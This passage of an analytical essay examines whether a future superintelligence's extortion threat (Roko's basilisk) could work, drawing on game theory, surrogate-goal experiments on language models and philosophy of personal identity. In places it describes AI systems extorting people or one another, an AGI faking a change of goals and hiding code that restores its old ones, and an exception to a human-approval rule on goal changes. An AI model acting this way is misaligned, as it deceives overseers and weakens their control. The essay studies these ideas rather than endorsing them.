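Bob saves $400 and Alice loses nothing, so she has no reason to object. But she has no reason to switch either, and Bob may need to make his agent slightly more stubborn about threats of advertising. He also still loses $180 to extortion, because the surrogate goal only removes the damage from threats that fail.

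The arrangement works only if the agent cares about something it knows to be harmless. If the agent reasoned that burning money does Bob no harm and gave in only 20% of the time, Alice would lose an average of $20 on that threat (0.2 × $300 − 0.8 × $100 = −$20) and would go back to advertisements. She must also believe that the goal is real. Baumann points out that an agent with such a goal has an incentive to hide it, because revealing it invites threats.

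A surrogate goal can fail in other ways. A threatener might threaten both the original goal and the surrogate. The surrogate might interfere with everyday decisions unless it concerns something very rare or takes effect only in response to a threat. A surrogate that is harder to threaten than the original goal would hurt threateners, who might then punish the agent for adopting it, while one that is easier to threaten would attract more extortion. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other side, which makes it hard to match the two threats.

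Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. Just telling the model about the surrogate goal worked much less well than training it further on examples or splitting the task into three prompts. In the three-prompt method, the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and then responded to a prompt that didn't mention surrogate goals. Both methods were about equally good at getting the model to respond to the two kinds of threat in the same way, but the three-prompt method disturbed its other behavior less.

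This shows that the behavior can be programmed, at least approximately. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026, and the models could respond only by giving in or refusing. The comparison also didn't test how threateners behave, so it gives no evidence that a real one would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it.

### Improving the outcome without predicting it

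Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called safe Pareto improvements in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would have played the original game, so the parties don't need to agree on who would have won or what would be fair.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate the idea with a version of chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The players first agree to write down the word "dare" or "swerve", and they bind themselves to actions and payments that depend on what they wrote.

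| Words chosen | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged, and a player who was going to dare should still dare. If both dare, they use a lottery that makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise, which cuts the average loss from 9 to 2. In the other three cases, player 2 makes a concession larger than swerving, which only player 2 can do and which is worth 8 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. Player 1 then gives back 3 if only player 1 dared, 5 if only player 2 did, and 4 if both swerved.

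A player who is sure of winning can therefore sign without giving anything up. This is the agreement's main advantage over a fair split, which someone who expects to win has no reason to accept. Its drawback is that it does not change the balance of bargaining power, so a threatener that would have extorted the target in the original game still does.

The players must be able to make binding commitments and, in this example, to pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if the players can sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the outcome, safe improvements exist in essentially every game that isn't a pure contest over a fixed total. Finding one may be harder. Their earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), gives efficient methods for deciding whether an improvement exists in some settings but shows that the problem is computationally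 hard in others.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a version for programs that read each other. The programs first compute the default outcome. If it would be wasteful, they "renegotiate" to an outcome that is better for both. Under the paper's assumptions, nobody is worse off than if they had fully conceded to the other side's demands. In the extortion game, that would limit the target's loss to 10 instead of 100.

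But an agent that expects a milder outcome if bargaining fails may demand more, much as insured people may take more risks. If its counterparts foresee this, they may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni makes the same objection to Yudkowsky's proposal that each side start from the division it thinks fair and then offer fallback outcomes, each worse for both sides, until the two lists meet. A ruthless AI system might decline this procedure because it expects its opponent to bargain harder once the worst conflict is ruled out. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

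### Bargains and norms that ignore threats

Another approach is to divide gains without rewarding the ability to do harm. Some older bargaining solutions do reward it. Suppose A and B can share 100 by cooperating and get 0 each if they part ways, but A can also make B lose 50 by giving up 5 itself. If they measure their gains from the outcome where A carries out that threat, with A at -5 and B at -50, they have 155 to divide. Splitting it equally leaves A with 72.5 and B with 27.5. If they measure from 0 each, they get 50 each, and A gains nothing from being able to hurt B.

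In 2022, a LessWrong contributor called Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, an attempt to build this kind of resistance to threats into a general bargaining solution. Any such solution has to separate what an agent would do for its own sake from what it would do only to gain leverage, so the problem of finding the right baseline remains. The solution also protects agents only from counterparts that use it or expect others to. For example, an agent that has already committed to 72.5 will not accept 50 just because the bargaining solution is 50.

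In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch is more optimistic about agents that can only reason about one another from afar. He thinks they are more likely to converge on broad norms than to strike detailed bargains in pairs. An agent that can't model each distant stranger can still consider what many kinds of agent would endorse, and respect for other agents' boundaries is a plausible answer. Critch concludes that ideas about distant trade pose no powerful hazard that survives careful reasoning.

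If Critch's argument is right, it counts heavily against extortion, since few agents want a norm that permits others to extort them. But the argument is informal, and an agent that expects always to be the stronger party may not endorse a norm against extortion. The results on program equilibrium also show that cruel behavior can be as stable as kind behavior once everyone expects it. Critch's argument gives a reason to think that agents would settle on the kinder behavior, but it doesn't prove that they would.

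### What carries over to people alive now

Most of these results apply only to AI systems dealing with one another. The donor cannot exchange programs or sign a binding agreement with an agent that does not exist. Baumann also doubts that people can deliberately take on a surrogate goal. A person can't easily make herself dread platinum spheres, even if she decides to say that she does.

The commitment race applies to her, but less than it might seem to. An agent could commit to punishing refusers before it looked at how people in her time had responded. But Kokotajlo's cowards give in only to commitments they have learned about, so to give in as they do, she would have to work out that this agent had made one. As with the frightened Alice, the agent gains nothing from a commitment she would have expected either way. She could still suffer if the agent overestimated how well people like her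 could predict it, and none of these models shows how well they can.

Extortion between AI systems could also hurt people who have received no demand. Baumann considers an AI system that controls valuable resources and has learned to care about what humans want. Another system that wanted those resources could threaten to kill people unless it got them. Those people's own policy of refusing would not protect them, because the demand would be made to the first system. Giving that system a surrogate goal might protect them.

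Developers' decisions today could affect whether that option remains open. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems or the people supervising them might make commitments that rule out safe improvements later. Suppose a company forbids its system to change its goals without human approval. The rule is a sensible precaution against the system drifting away from what people want, but if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for that case. Developers would have to write it so that the system could not use it to change its goals for other reasons.

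## Whether people can know a future agent well enough to be threatened by it

In the story of Alice and Bob, Alice pays because she has read Bob's code. The donor has no code to read, only an argument about what a certain kind of agent would want. She could reach the same conclusion from that argument whether the agent that eventually arrived punished people or not. Yudkowsky's answer to Roko depends largely on this gap in her knowledge.

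### Being believed without punishing anyone

If the donor pays, she does so because of what she believes, and nothing the agent does later increases the payment. In a 2014 comment reprinted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that a blackmailing AI system would "much prefer to have you believe that it is blackmailing you" and use no resources to follow through.

Yudkowsky compared this with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A player does best by defecting while the other cooperates in the belief that both will. To rule that out, the other player has to know a great deal about how the first makes decisions. Yudkowsky thought two AI systems might manage this if they knew each other well enough and badly wanted to cooperate. He did not think any human could do the same with a future superintelligence, even a human who was deliberately trying to become a target. He also asked why anyone would try, since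 success would only give the blackmailer a reason to make a real threat.

Yudkowsky put no numbers on this, but the invented payoffs of the extortion game can illustrate how much knowledge the threat needs. Let r₁ be the chance that a target complies if the agent really would punish her for refusing, and r₀ the chance that she complies if it would not. (Neither is the r used earlier for the chance of punishment.) Compared with pretending, real punishment gains the agent 50 for each additional person who complies and costs it 5 for each person who refuses. It is worthwhile only if

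(r₁ − r₀) × 50 > (1 − r₁) × 5.

If r₁ is 30%, the right-hand side is 3.5, so r₀ has to be more than 7 percentage points lower.

| Compliance with a real punisher (r₁) | Compliance with a pretender (r₀) must be below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 89% |

This is the earlier 9% threshold in another form.

If people cannot tell the two apart, r₁ equals r₀ and the agent never gains by punishing, as with the frightened Alice. Reducing the agent's loss from punishing shrinks the gap it needs between r₁ and r₀ but does not remove it. If the loss were 0.05 instead of 5, a gap of 0.07 points would be enough when r₁ is 30%.

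The condition also suggests whom an extortionist would pick. Suppose 1,000 people have thought about the agent. Fifty understand it so well that they would pay only if it would really punish them, 200 would pay out of dread whatever the agent was like, and 750 would refuse regardless. If the agent punished everyone who refused, it would gain 2,500 from the fifty but spend 3,750 punishing the 750. It would do better to threaten only the fifty, who would all pay. This is presumably why Yudkowsky angrily told Roko in 2010 not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might blackmail him. Yudkowsky added that he doubted anyone foolish enough to try would know the necessary detail, and that he wasn't sure he knew it himself.

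In 2014 he mentioned further obstacles to the threat but didn't describe them, in case someone found a way around the first obstacle. The others may be sound, but nobody else can evaluate them.

Agents that meet face to face also have an incentive to pretend. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider an AI system that could rewrite its own goals so that others would believe its threats and promises. The system would serve its original goals better by convincing others that it had changed them without actually doing so. Others would know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. Even reading the system's code might not be enough, because it could hide a virus that later restored its old goals.

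Their paper lists several ways such a system could show others its goals. It could publish its code, make the code easier to understand, or let a program inspect the code and report only the system's goals. Its actions would also provide some evidence. But a system has to exist before it can do any of these things, so none of them helps the donor. Miller and colleagues also expect that a system that quickly became the most powerful agent would not change its goals, because it would not have to care how others treated it.

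### Whether a crude model is enough

Someone who thinks the threat could work can reply that people don't need to know an agent in detail to predict some of its behavior. Hardly anyone can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. Similarly, people might know little about a superintelligence except that it would want to exist and would use any means that helped.

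The condition partly supports this reply. In the earlier example, Alice only needed to read Bob with about 52% accuracy, which makes r₁ 52.4% and r₀ 47.6%, just enough of a gap. With these payoffs, the agent needs people to be only slightly better than chance at telling a punisher from a pretender, far less than the "very strong knowledge" Yudkowsky asked for.

The traits of a superintelligence that are easy to predict don't show whether it would carry out its threats. An agent that would carry them out and one that only pretends it would are equally intelligent, and both want to exist and to be feared. They differ only in what they do to someone who has already refused, when punishing her brings no further gain. People can work out from the rules of chess why a queen is worth more than a pawn, but they have no similar way to work out whether a rational agent would carry out a threat that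 has failed. Philosophers have disagreed about that since the Cold War.

A slight ability to tell real punishers from pretenders would also seldom change a sensible person's decision. Suppose the target is sure that the agent will exist and that complying would protect her, and she should comply if she puts the chance that it is a real punisher above 10%. Her model of the agent is right 60% of the time. If she starts at 5% and the model predicts a punisher, she should move to about 7%, so she still refuses. If she starts at 30% and it predicts a pretender, she should drop to about 22%, so she still complies. The model affects her choice only if she starts between roughly 7% and 14%.

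Everyone outside that range behaves the same way towards both kinds of agent. If 30% of the targets were inside the range and the rest always refused, r₁ would be 18% and r₀ would be 12%, a gap of 6 points, which is less than the 8.2 points the agent needs. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the range would run from about 1% to 50%, and the threat would be much more realistic.

A defender who thinks that people and the agent follow the same few steps of reasoning can give a stronger version of the reply. On this account, r₁ could be close to 100% and r₀ close to zero, even though people understand almost nothing else about the agent.

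However, a superintelligence could go through the human's steps in a sealed-off part of its mind, much as programmers run suspicious software in a sandbox, and then overrule the result. The defender answers that the human must then have been mistaken to accept the argument. But a human who has made this mistake gives in whether the agent accepts the argument or overrules it, so r₁ and r₀ are equal again and the threat still fails.

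### What changes when one agent can simulate another

Computer programs can sometimes get the knowledge of another agent that people lack. Work on program equilibrium assumes that both players can read each other without reducing their payoffs. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies the case where only one player can read the other, and doing so reduces that player's payoff.

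In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system is honest, it makes a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble might have told it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice has no way to check, so she expects this and walks away. Bobble then shares some of its code, and she can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the system and find out what it will do.

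In one possible outcome, Alice still walks away. In the other, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice pays for the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts the system without checking. Compared with no deal, she gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Some cheating remains because Alice would stop checking if there were none.

Here, being able to check makes both sides better off, but in extortion, a target who can read the threatener is easier to threaten. Kovařík and colleagues give a small game where this happens. The target's payoff comes first in each cell.

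| | Other player goes left | Other player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Reader goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Reader goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the reader cannot see the other player's choice in advance, the other player goes left, because left is better for him whatever she does. She then goes down and gets 2. If she can see his choice in advance at no cost, there is a second stable outcome, in which he goes right, she sees this and goes up, and she gets only 1. In that outcome the ability to read him hurts her, even though nobody forces her to use it. If someone paid her to look, the second outcome would be the only stable one.

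A potential victim of extortion is in the position of the player who reads the other. An agent gains nothing by committing itself to punish her if she cannot read it, which strengthens Yudkowsky's question about why anyone would try to acquire that knowledge. The paper's results also suggest that ignorance can be stable. When simulation takes effort or resources, any pair of fixed choices that was an equilibrium without it remains one. For example, if the target expects the agent to be lenient, she refuses its demands without studying it, and since she isn't studying it, the agent has no reason to be anything but lenient. Most people, who have never studied a possible superintelligence and never will, seem to be in this position.

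The model assumes that the reader always does whatever is best for her given what she finds. It therefore doesn't cover a target who reads the agent's code, sees that the agent is a real punisher, and refuses anyway.

The agent's ability to make random choices is another obstacle. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a game in which Alice can read the probabilities in a robot's program but can't predict its random choices. In its version, Alice and the robot's owner, Bob, each gain $20,000 if she trusts the robot and it cooperates, but she loses $100,000 if it steals from her. A robot that cooperates 83.5% of the time is still just worth trusting, so Bob has no reason to build one that cooperates more often. But trusting that robot is worth only $200 to Alice on average, less than the $2,000 cost of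 reading its program, so she neither reads the program nor trusts the robot. The paper proves that learning only the probabilities never helps in games where the robot acts after seeing what the other player has done.

The agent in the extortion game also acts after seeing what the target did, and similar arithmetic applies. If it punishes one refuser in ten, the target loses 10 on average by refusing, the same as by paying, so an agent that wanted to save effort would punish no more often than that. But then the target gains nothing by discovering the agent's policy. If examining the agent takes any effort, she won't bother, and once she stops, the agent has no reason to punish anyone who refuses. The threat works only if something prevents the agent from reducing the punishment in this way.

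All these results assume the simulation is accurate. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that the other side might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is being simulated. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) describes a device that takes two agents' code and shows them a simulation of their own encounter before they act. In the simplest version, the agents can behave one way inside the simulation and another way outside it. The paper therefore considers a device that the simulated agents can use too, so the simulations are nested.

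A person imagining a superintelligence is about as far as possible from knowing it well enough to be threatened by it. The agent would easily distinguish itself from the version imagined by someone reading a forum in 2010, so it could do nothing even if that person had imagined it as merciless.

The engineers who trained the agent would be best placed to know it. They could run early versions many times and see what those versions did to people who had refused them. For these engineers, r₁ and r₀ might differ, but they could change the design, as the makers of Roko's benevolent agent could.

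### Agents that want opposite things

Even a donor who could recognize a real punisher would need to know what it wanted from her. Critics raised a similar problem for Pascal's wager, which Roko later compared to his own argument. Pascal relied on an infinite reward for believing in God, and Denis Diderot replied that an imam could argue the same way.

Duncan assesses the strength of this reply in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. If one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, the wager no longer favors Christianity, but it still favors believing in one of them over believing in neither. The non-believer can respond that there might be a god who saves only skeptics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention another possibility, the philosopher Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people for betting on him.

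Some critics think that any chance of a god who favors skeptics, however small, defeats Pascal's wager, because belief and skepticism then both have an infinite expected reward. Duncan disagrees. He imagines an urn of a million marbles, all black except one white one, and two lottery tickets. The first ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and the second wins if someone draws the white one. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have the same infinite expected value, yet it would be absurd not to prefer the first. Duncan therefore replaces infinity with a finite number as large as anyone likes. Christian belief is then the better bet if the god who favors Christians is more probable than the god who favors skeptics, and other considerations make no practical difference.

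The donor can apply the same method to superintelligences. One possible agent punishes people who did not help to build it, and another punishes people who helped to build the first. The second agent might have conflicting goals, or it might want to discourage people from giving in to extortion. Suppose refusing carries a 15% chance of punishment by the first agent, and helping carries a 12% chance of punishment by the second. Refusing then raises her chance of punishment by 3 percentage points, less than the 10 points that would justify helping, so she should keep her money.

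This answer depends on how bad the punishment is. If both agents would inflict a harm of 10,000, she needs a difference of only a tenth of a percentage point, so 3 points is more than enough. As the two punishments grow equally, her decision comes to depend only on which agent is more likely, as in Duncan's version of the wager. If the punishments differ, their relative severity matters too. If the first agent would inflict a harm of 10,000 and the second a harm of 15,000, her expected loss is 1,500 if she refuses and 1,800 plus what she gives if she helps.

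Defenders of the threat reply that the possibilities need not cancel out. Almost any agent would want to exist, but it would need some special motive to punish its own supporters or a rival's. An agent deciding which threat to carry out might also naturally choose the version most people have heard of. These are fair points, and the two probabilities are very unlikely to be exactly equal.

But neither point shows that helping is safer. An agent that wants to exist has a reason to want help, but that doesn't give it a reason to punish people who withheld it. Possible superintelligences also compete with one another, because work that makes one more likely can make another less likely. A donor to one project might therefore annoy the agent that a different project builds. Fame also doesn't help a real punisher, because it raises the number of people who would comply with a real punisher and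 with a pretender by about the same amount.

A benevolent superintelligence might also oppose the threat. Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that it would cancel out whatever people had done in response to genuine blackmail, so that no other superintelligence would have a motive to blackmail them. He did not explain how. If it succeeded, frightened donors would not have helped the extortionist, and the 50 in the payoff table would shrink towards zero.

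Duncan grants that scripture seems to make a Christian god more probable than a god of skeptics, who has none. But he lists reasons to distrust scripture, including inconsistencies between the gospels, and argues that a responsible person should not rate the Christian god as more probable. The evidence about superintelligences is thinner. Stories about an agent that punishes refusers show what people have imagined, but the agent's designers, goals and decision theory are all still undecided. Someone who can say only that some possible agents are probably likelier than others doesn't know which way to bet.

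### Small chances of enormous harm

Some defenders accept that the probability is low but argue that the punishment would be severe enough to outweigh it. Decision theorists call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging, a problem that Yudkowsky posed in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2009.

In Bostrom's story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with more money than it holds. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps raising his offer. He points out that however small a chance Pascal gives him of keeping his word, some reward is large enough to make the deal worthwhile. Pascal hands over the wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

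Threats can work in the same way. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI system that wants only paperclips. Someone tells it that he controls the universe and will destroy every paperclip in it unless the system gives him some small thing. They suggest that a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth could be enough to make the system give in, and that a system might want to change its own goals to prevent this.

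Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed several ways to avoid paying the mugger, and they help the donor to different degrees:

- **Limit how much any outcome can matter.** If no harm to her can count for more than 1,000,000 on the scale of the extortion game, she should ignore any threat that raises her chance of punishment by less than 1 in 100,000. But Roko put the chance of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500, so this limit would not have helped him.
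- **Let the probability fall as the claim grows.** A mugger who promises ten times as much has not become ten times as believable. The donor has even less to go on, because nobody has told her how bad the punishment would be. She imagined it herself, and imagining something worse gives her no new evidence. Still, a superintelligence might find it easy to make a punishment worse, so the probability may fall more slowly for her than for Pascal.
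- **Distrust stories in which one person can affect vast numbers of others.** The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty of this kind. It gives her little protection from a harm that would fall only on her, but it does count against the idea that her gift could shape the whole future, which is the agent's reason for wanting it. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could force people to reject even overwhelming evidence that they were in such a position.
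- **Refuse as a matter of policy.** A person who pays one mugger can expect more of them. Someone who responds to imagined punishments has a similar problem, because she can always imagine another agent that wants the opposite and would hurt her more. Duncan discusses a related worry about rival sects that outbid each other by promising ever better heavens.

Defenders object that the comparison with a mugger is unfair. Hardly anyone believes a stranger in the street has magic powers, but many serious people expect superintelligence within decades. This difference is real, so the donor can't dismiss the agent just because it sounds fantastic.

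Whether a person should give in depends on how much refusing would raise her chance of punishment, not just on how likely a superintelligence is to exist. Suppose she gives it a 50% chance of existing and thinks that, if it exists, there is a 1% chance that it will punish people who refused and a 0.9% chance that it will punish people who helped. Refusing then raises her chance of punishment by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000, so she should help if the punishment is more than 2,000 times as bad as helping. But if the 1% estimate is too high by just over 0.1 percentage points, helping is the more dangerous choice. Nobody can estimate a superintelligence's attitudes that precisely, and a worse punishment makes an error more harmful without making the estimate more accurate.

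### How to test whether people can tell

Experimenters could measure something like r₁ and r₀ with existing AI systems. They would train some systems to carry out their threats when people refuse to comply, and others to make the same threats but drop them after a refusal. Participants would decide whether to comply using only information that was available before the training. If participants complied equally often with both kinds of system, they would have given the first kind no reason to follow through. The experimenters could then add information, such as the training data, the code or a chance to run the system, one piece at a time to see when participants began to tell the two kinds apart.

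If people failed this test, that would be good evidence that the donor can't predict a superintelligence well enough to be threatened by it, since she knows less about it than they would know about a present-day system. Passing would be weaker evidence that she can, because a superintelligence might be much harder to predict than any system available for the test.

Defenders have so far argued only in words that humans and the agent follow the same short argument, and the claim needs a different kind of test. Someone could write a simple program that decides whether to give in to a threat and a far more complex one that later decides whether to punish, spelling out every step of their reasoning. The claim would be much stronger if the complex program did better by punishing even though the simple one could represent only a few of its steps. Someone would still have to show that a person thinking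 about a superintelligence resembles the simple program in the relevant way.

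## Whether the punishment could reach the people threatened

Even if the agent really would punish people, the donor would have nothing to fear for herself unless it could reach her. It might reach her if she is still alive when it arrives, if it punishes a copy of her after her death, or if she is already such a copy without knowing it.

### A target who is still alive

Roko's threat, as LessWrong quotes it, is against the donors themselves and doesn't mention copies. If a superintelligence arrives while a donor is alive, it can hurt her as any powerful enemy could, so this version of the threat needs no unusual assumptions about persons or minds.

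How much the threat should worry her depends on when the agent might exist. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a defense of the argument, describes an agent that arises within a few decades after the target thinks about it. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of arriving each year and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of punishing refusers and sparing everyone else. A 40-year-old with 45 years left has about a 60% chance of seeing it arrive, so refusing raises her chance of punishment by about 12 percentage points, just enough to make complying worthwhile. For a 75-year-old with ten years left, the increase is under 4 points, so she should refuse.

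Helping could also make things worse for an older donor, because if her help works, the agent arrives sooner, when she is more likely to be alive. An agent that arrived after her death could still hurt her grandchildren, and that threat doesn't depend on an exotic premise either.

### Rebuilding someone from records

Once the target is dead, the agent has to create someone to punish. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that it might scan the internet for people who had thought about it and defied it, then simulate them. It might also simulate roughly average minds with the same thoughts, or whole classes of people with similar outlooks. But sharing the target's thought would not make an average mind the target, any more than reading the same forum post would make a stranger the target.

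Bringing back a particular person would take a great deal of information. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells, and storing even one bit for each would take about 12 terabytes. Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day for 50 years would leave roughly 100 megabytes of text, about a hundred-thousandth as much.

This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because brains have a lot in common and many of their details probably don't matter to who someone is. Recordings, genetic data and other people's memories would help too. But even a superintelligence couldn't recover a fact that left no trace. If two different childhoods would have produced the same surviving records, the agent couldn't tell which one the donor had. It could build both people, but at most one would have her memories. A preserved brain might contain much of what the records lack.

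A MetaFilter post, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), repeats a claim that some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase the evidence a future AI would need to copy them. The AI would also need evidence that a person had thought about it and refused, so someone who did so privately would be hard to identify as a target.

### Whether harm to a copy is harm to the original

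Tom Chivers gives the usual reason to fear for a copy of yourself, which is that a perfect copy of your mind would in effect be you, so making one amounts to bringing you back to life. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (West Coast Stat Views, 2026) reproduces the passage.

Philosophers often discuss this claim using a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine on Earth records the exact state of a traveler's body and then destroys the body, and a machine on Mars builds an identical one out of local matter. The person who steps out remembers the traveler's whole life. The question is whether the traveler has gone to Mars or has died and been replaced by a replica.

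On the psychological-continuity view, a person survives as whoever inherits her memories, character and intentions in the right way, so an accurate copy of the dead donor could be the donor. But some defenders of this view say the inheritance must have its normal cause, a continuously working brain, which would rule out a copy inferred from records. Many also hold that a person survives only if she has a single successor, since one person can't be two people. On that version, if an agent made two equally good copies, neither would be her, and punishing a million such copies would not punish her either.

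On the bodily-continuity view, a person lasts only as long as her body, or enough of her brain, does. The traveler dies on Earth, and a simulation of the donor is a new person who wrongly remembers being her. The agent cannot punish the donor after her death, however good its records are, unless someone has preserved her brain.

Parfit thought that what matters is psychological connection rather than identity. This connection can have any cause, comes in degrees and can hold between one person and several others. On this view, the donor would have reason to care about each accurate copy of her much as she cares about her own future, even if there were a million of them, and less reason to care about a rough copy. But Parfit also said that his view made him less concerned about his own future. A donor who reacted the same way might fear every version of the punishment less.

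Commenters on Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed*, a half-joking essay about such scenarios, disagree similarly. A doctoral student in neuroscience argued that a mind is information, so caring about a simulated copy of yourself is about as justified as caring about the similar mind that will later occupy your body. Another commenter objected that people care about their future selves because they will become them, but they won't become their copies. A third suggested that only unbroken consciousness matters, and the student replied that anesthesia and dreamless sleep interrupt consciousness too.

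A donor who thinks of the copy as someone else may still not want it to suffer. Suppose she cares about a stranger's suffering 1% as much as her own. A punishment of 100 then counts as a loss of 1 to her, so she keeps her money. But if the agent would inflict a harm of 10,000, or 100 on each of a hundred copies, the loss to her is 100, the same as if she suffered the original punishment herself.

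But if the copy is a stranger, its resemblance to her adds nothing to the threat, and the agent could just as well threaten to torture people it had invented. She would also have to consider the agent's other victims, because helping to create an agent that tortures refusers endangers everyone else who refuses.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Someone who doesn't care what happens to her copies still has to consider whether she is a copy herself. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga describes Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battle station on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, tells him in a message that it has made a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the station. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are now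 reading the message. If Dup performs the actions of surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

Elga argues that Dr. Evil can't ignore the message, even though the Force can't reach the moon and he doesn't care what happens to Dup. Dr. Evil no longer knows that he is Dr. Evil, because Dup has the same memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind. He should think it equally likely that he is either of them. Since his plans are not worth that risk of torture, he should surrender, which would keep the Earth safe.

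Elga compares him to a man locked in the trunk of a car who knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that at 2:00 he will not remember the first awakening. When the man wakes, his lack of any memory of waking earlier is no evidence that it is 1:00.

Both verdicts rest on the principle that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." A centered world is a possible world with one person and one time picked out, so it describes someone's exact situation. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people picked out can't tell their situations apart from the inside. Elga rejects as absurd the stronger claim that indistinguishable situations deserve equal credence even when they belong to different possible worlds. That claim would commit you to thinking you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as the person you take yourself to be.

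Because of this restriction, the donor can use the principle to divide her belief among copies she already thinks exist, but it gives her no reason to think there are any.

Suppose she is certain that there are nine copies and one original, all having her present experiences, and that someone will punish every copy who refuses. She then has a 90% chance of being a copy. With the extortion game's payoffs, she loses 90 on average by refusing and 10 by complying, so she should comply.

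She should comply only if she thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the nine copies exist. A million copies would lower that threshold only to 10%, so adding copies beyond the first few hardly strengthens the threat.

Her view of personal identity doesn't help her here, because even if she thinks a person lasts only as long as her body, she still has to ask which body is hers. The view that simulated minds feel nothing could help, since she does feel things and so wouldn't be simulated, but she could still be a biological duplicate like Dup.

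### Doubts about indifference

Elga defends his principle with a case about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They let only Al wake up if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga claims that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a probability of 10%.

To see what follows, let p be the probability that Al would give to being the original if both had woken. Learning that only one of them woke, and how the coin decided which, should change his probability for heads to

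0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)).

This equals 10% only if p is 1/2. So if Elga is right about the coin, Al must think he is equally likely to be either man.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this argument is circular. If Al were 90% sure of being the original, waking up would raise his probability for heads to 50%. The claim that he learns nothing about the coin therefore holds only if he already thinks he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate. Elga told them that one could accept the claim as an undefended premise, but they see no independent reason to accept it. They still consider equal credence a sensible default when nothing favors either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

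Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, also rejects the default. A roulette player has good reason to assign a precise probability to each number, but nobody has a comparable reason to assign one to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks uncertainty about who one is resembles uncertainty about the attack. The symmetry between Dr. Evil and Dup requires only that Dr. Evil give both possibilities the same range of probabilities, such as 20% to 80%, or even 0 to 100%.

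The objection makes refusal defensible only if the donor's range for the probability that she is a copy extends below 10%. If her range is 20% to 80%, she loses between 20 and 80 on average by refusing, which is more than the 10 she loses by donating.

Weatherson also argues that indifference causes problems when there are infinitely many copies. In his example, Dr. Evil makes endless duplicates of a woman called Morgan and wipes each one's memory every fifty years forever. He writes her serial number on her left leg and the number of wipes on her right, both in invisible ink. If she supposes that the left number is 57, indifference makes her certain that the right one is larger, because only 58 of the infinitely many possible numbers are not. If she supposes that the right number is 68, she becomes certain that the left one is at least as large, and the same happens with any other numbers.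 Weatherson admits that this is not strictly a contradiction. The problem also doesn't arise for a threat involving only nine copies.

Some philosophers reject Elga's starting point. They think a person's evidence depends partly on what is really in front of him. On this view, the real Dr. Evil has evidence that Dup lacks, even though everything seems the same to both.

### Whether anyone would make the copies

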